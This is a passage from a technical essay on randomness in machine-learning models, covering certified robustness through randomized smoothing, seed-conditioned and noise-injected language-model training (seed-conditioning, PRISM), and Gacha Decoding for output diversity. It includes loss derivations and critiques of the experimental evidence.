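With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.64, measured on colour values between 0 and 1. An attacker who changed all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2 steps out of 255 would move it a distance of 0.5. At that distance, a single noisy copy is classified correctly at least 61 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many copies is almost always right. Most of the attack tests allow changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, which can move an image a distance of 1.74, well outside this guarantee.

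The guarantee applies to the exact vote over all possible noise, which is a deterministic function of the image. Even an attacker who knows everything about the system cannot change the winner by altering the image within the stated distance. The method is random only because a program has to estimate the vote from a finite sample of noise, and it can decline to answer when the sampled vote is too close.

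Adding noise to the image itself gives a robustness guarantee that holds for any base classifier. A learned mixed strategy that takes its randomness from a separate seed has no such guarantee, because a tiny change to the image could alter the answer on every seed at once. Its robustness therefore has to be measured by attacking it, and finding a strong enough attack is difficult.

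## Language models that learn to use random prefixes

Ordinary language-model training minimises average cross-entropy, which a model cannot reduce by using a seed unrelated to the answer. Yet two methods produce language models whose answers vary with random input, without any worst-case objective. Seed-conditioning keeps each random prefix attached to one training example, so using the prefix can reduce this loss. PRISM draws new noise every time, which removes that incentive, and it provides weaker evidence that models learn to use the noise.

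### Random letters before each example

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted models to give many different valid answers to the same request. They built four small tasks whose answers a computer can check. In sibling discovery, a hidden graph connects 5 parents to 500 children each, and the model must name two children and then the parent they share. In triangle discovery, the model must find three points that are all connected to each other in a hidden graph of 999 points. The other two tasks ask for a scrambled list of links that form a ring or a line when put in order.

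The model has to infer the hidden graphs from examples. Its score is the share of 1,024 generated answers that are valid, new and different from one another. A program that drew sibling answers evenly from the whole graph would score above 0.9, because the 50,000 training examples cover less than a tenth of the possible answers.

Seed-conditioning gives each training example its own prefix of random capital letters, ten by default, and uses new prefixes at test time. Nagarajan and colleagues applied this to Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and to a small GPT-2 with 86 million. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so any variation in the answers had to come from the prefix.

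Both models still gave many different answers that were valid and new. Longer prefixes raised the score, and random prefixes with greedy decoding did about as well as ordinary sampling, and sometimes better. Nagarajan and colleagues had not expected arbitrary prefixes to provide useful variation, and write that they "do not understand this presently."

The comparison with sampling has some weaknesses. Without seeds, the Gemma models scored almost zero even when sampled, because they kept giving the same answer. A model that had learned the range of valid answers would vary when sampled, so this baseline had failed at the task. For GPT-2 on the two graph tasks, the advantage of seeds depended on a default setting that restricts sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. Without a seed, the first token always comes from the same 50, but a new seed can change that set. Seeds did not help a diffusion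 model on sibling discovery or make news summaries more varied.

### What a fixed pairing changes

The case against randomness under average loss assumes that the seed carries no information about the target. A random prefix meets this condition when the experimenters assign it, but each example then keeps the same prefix throughout training. With about 141 trillion possible ten-letter prefixes, 50,000 random ones are almost certainly all different, so each identifies a single example.

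A model that ignores the prefix can learn only how often each answer occurs in the training set. If the 50,000 answers all differ, its cross-entropy cannot fall below ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A model that memorises the answer to each prefix can bring its training loss close to zero.

At least one of the models did memorise them. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to predict all the tokens of an answer at once. When they gave it prefixes from the training set, it reproduced the matching examples perfectly, which it could not have done without using the prefixes.

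The apparent conflict with the average-loss argument therefore comes from the finite dataset. This is an inference, because Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the pairing is fixed but leave open why the method works. On new pairs of prefix and answer, the prefix again carries no information about the answer, so a model that ignores it has the lowest expected loss.

Image generators had an earlier version of this problem. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2017), Isola, Zhu and colleagues gave a network random noise along with an image to convert, such as an outline to turn into a photo. The network learned to ignore the noise. BicycleGAN, a successor from the same year, trained the generator to use the noise in two ways. In one, a second network computed the generator's random code from the real target image, so the code helped to predict that image.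 In the other, the system had to recover a random code from the generated image, which is impossible if the generator ignores the code.

### Nearly tied answers

Memorisation explains why a model would respond to the prefixes it trained on, but not why it would respond to new ones, which have no stored answer. Some of the models may also have had little chance to memorise. For Gemma on sibling discovery, the settings list 7,500 steps, each with four sequences of 32 tokens. Each sequence fits only one or two examples, which implies about one pass through the data. Every prefix is new during a first pass, so it cannot help the model predict the answer. On the ring task, the settings imply at least six passes and probably more than a hundred.

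Greedy decoding may explain much of the variation. In sibling discovery, 2,500 children are equally likely to come first, so a well-trained model gives all of them nearly the same probability. Very small differences in probability then determine which one greedy decoding picks.

Suppose a new prefix randomly shifts each child's probability up or down by about 10 percent. This raises the expected loss on the first child by only about 0.005, compared with a minimum of 7.8. Yet almost every prefix makes a different child the most likely, as long as the model's fixed preferences among the children are much smaller than these shifts. The model then only has to continue with a valid sibling and the right parent. Its answers can therefore vary widely even if it has almost learned to ignore the prefix. The recall experiment of von Oswald and colleagues has the same problem.

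Giving each example a new prefix every time it appears in training could separate the two explanations. If greedy answers still varied as much, the fixed pairing would not be necessary. Reporting how much the output probabilities change between prefixes would also help.

### Fresh noise in PRISM

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use noise that has no fixed pairing. For creative writing, they collected stories from eight other language models for each of 10,000 prompts, then selected four good stories per prompt that differed as much as possible. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these stories.

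During training, they added normally distributed noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) of a few special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text or the end of a turn. They drew new noise for every pass through the network, and kept adding noise when the model generated answers.

Xu and colleagues argue in their main text that a model can use the noise to choose among the valid answers and have "the same expected loss" as one that ignores the noise. This claim is incorrect if the noise is independent of the answer.

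For a given prompt, let P(y) be the share of training targets equal to y, and let p_r(y) be the model's probability for y when the noise is r. The expected cross-entropy is then

E[ −Σ P(y) log p_R(y) ] = H(P) + E[ D(P ‖ p_R) ].

H(P) is the entropy of the targets, which no model can reduce. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p_R equals P. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only if the model gives the same probabilities for almost every value of the noise.

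The calculated losses below are for four equally common answers. In each row, the model favours one answer, which the noise selects at random.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Probability of each other answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.46 |

In every row, each answer has a probability of 0.25 when averaged over the noise. But cross-entropy is computed for each draw before averaging, and the favoured answer is wrong three times out of four. If each noise value instead had a fixed answer, as the prefixes do in seed-conditioning, the loss in the last row would be only 0.03.

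In its appendix, *PRISM* weakens its claim about the loss to "near-identical" and suggests that committing to one answer is easier to learn than spreading probability over several. In its limitations section, it acknowledges that a model can ignore the noise and still be optimal, and that the explanation for the observed behaviour is empirical.

The softer claim has some merit for long texts. The difference between the first and last rows is about 2.1 for a whole answer, or 0.002 per token over a story of 1,000 tokens, which is a weak pressure against using the noise in a short training run. But it is still a penalty, so it gives the model no reason to use the noise. The model could not benefit from memorising which noise went with which story either, because each of the roughly 40,000 stories appeared in training once, with one draw of noise.

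### How much the noise contributes

Xu and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed. The table gives their results on WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Diversity measures how much 30 stories for the same prompt differ from one another, and quality is a score from two language models acting as judges. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

| Training stories | Noise in training | Noise in generation | Qwen diversity | Qwen quality | Llama diversity | Llama quality |
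|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | No | No | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Random selection | No | Yes | 33.4 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Diverse selection | No | No | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Diverse selection | Yes | No | 37.7 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 46.6 |
| Diverse selection | Yes | Yes | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

Most of the gain in diversity comes from the choice of stories. Diverse selection alone raises the Qwen score by 9.2 points, and the complete method adds only 1.3 more. For Llama the figures are 8.8 and 1.2.

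Adding noise during generation increases diversity in the noise-trained models, by 3.7 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Llama. But it also increases diversity in models trained without noise, by 2.5 and 6.7 points respectively. On a second benchmark, which asks for continuations of published books, the increase was larger without noise training for both Qwen and Llama. More varied output therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to use the noise, because disturbing any model's input can have that effect.

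The quality scores are better evidence. Noise during generation lowers quality in models trained without it and raises quality in models trained with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the noise has become a signal for choosing among answers. But the noise-trained models may just do worse on inputs unlike those they trained on. The noise vector for Qwen is about 38 percent as long as a typical embedding, and its length hardly varies between draws, so an input without noise is unlike anything the model saw in training. Removing the noise could therefore lower quality even if the model treated all noise draws alike.

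Drawing the noise once and reusing it for all 30 stories would test how the model uses it. If the model only needs some noise to be present, quality should be as high as with fresh noise. If different draws lead to different stories, reusing one draw should lower diversity. Greedy decoding would show the effect of the noise more clearly, because ordinary sampling also adds randomness to the published story results.

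A separate test of noise levels may overstate the effect of noise by comparing a fine-tuned model with one that had not been fine-tuned. Diversity rose from 30.2 without noise to 41.4 at the chosen level, a much larger gain than in the main comparison, where the version with diverse stories and no noise scored 40.1. The 30.2 matches the score of the original Qwen model before any fine-tuning.

The evidence from mathematics is also limited. PRISM solved 7 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 5 when the noise was off during generation.

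### Random strings in the prompt

Models can also respond to a random string without any special training. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method from *String Seed of Thought* by adding random characters to the prompt and telling the model to let them inform the answer. The paper compared this with its own method, in which the model lists options for one decision at a time, such as the setting of a story, and an external random number generator picks one. Each choice affects the options for the next decision.

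They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct responses in a set. They counted only responses whose quality was at least 95 percent of the average for ordinary sampling on the same prompt. The table shows the scores for open-ended chat requests, with 256 responses per prompt for the first two models and 512 for the others.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Random string | Gacha Decoding |
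|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.84 | 2.89 | 13.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 9.87 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.62 | 3.77 | 15.01 |
| Inkling Large | 2.75 | 4.69 | 17.31 |

The random string helped a little, and in two of three models nearly all of its effect remained under greedy decoding. With 128 responses per prompt, switching to greedy decoding lowered the score from 3.35 to 3.08 for GPT-OSS, from 4.00 to 3.85 for Inkling, and from 4.60 to 3.54 for Qwen3.5-27B. The string is the only source of variation under greedy decoding, so the meaningless characters did lead these models to give different answers, though not very many.

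External random numbers worked much better than asking a model to be random. When Opus 4.8 had to choose at random from its own list of options, its score on chat fell from 10.61 to 5.34, and GPT-5.5's fell from 8.24 to 3.95. Geng and colleagues report that the model's choices were far from uniform and clustered around the middle of the list.

These scores measure how varied the final answers were. They don't measure how closely the choices followed a requested distribution, which is what a mixed strategy requires. Foster's tests measured this, and the models also did much better on them once they could request a random number.

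### Variety and failure rates

None of these experiments included a search for inputs that defeat the model, so they provide no evidence of resistance to an oblivious adversary. A model's responses to an adversarial prompt can be highly diverse and still all fail, for example if it gives a hundred different pieces of harmful advice.

More variety can come with more failures. On the chat requests, 94.8 percent of Opus 4.8's ordinary responses met the quality threshold, compared with 79.5 percent of its responses with Gacha Decoding. For Inkling, the share fell from 97.5 to 72.7 percent. These are averages over prompts, so the failure rate on the worst prompts may be much higher.

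The mathematics and programming scores in *PRISM* also don't measure reliability, because they count a problem as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but a 95 percent chance of giving a wrong answer to a user who asks only once.
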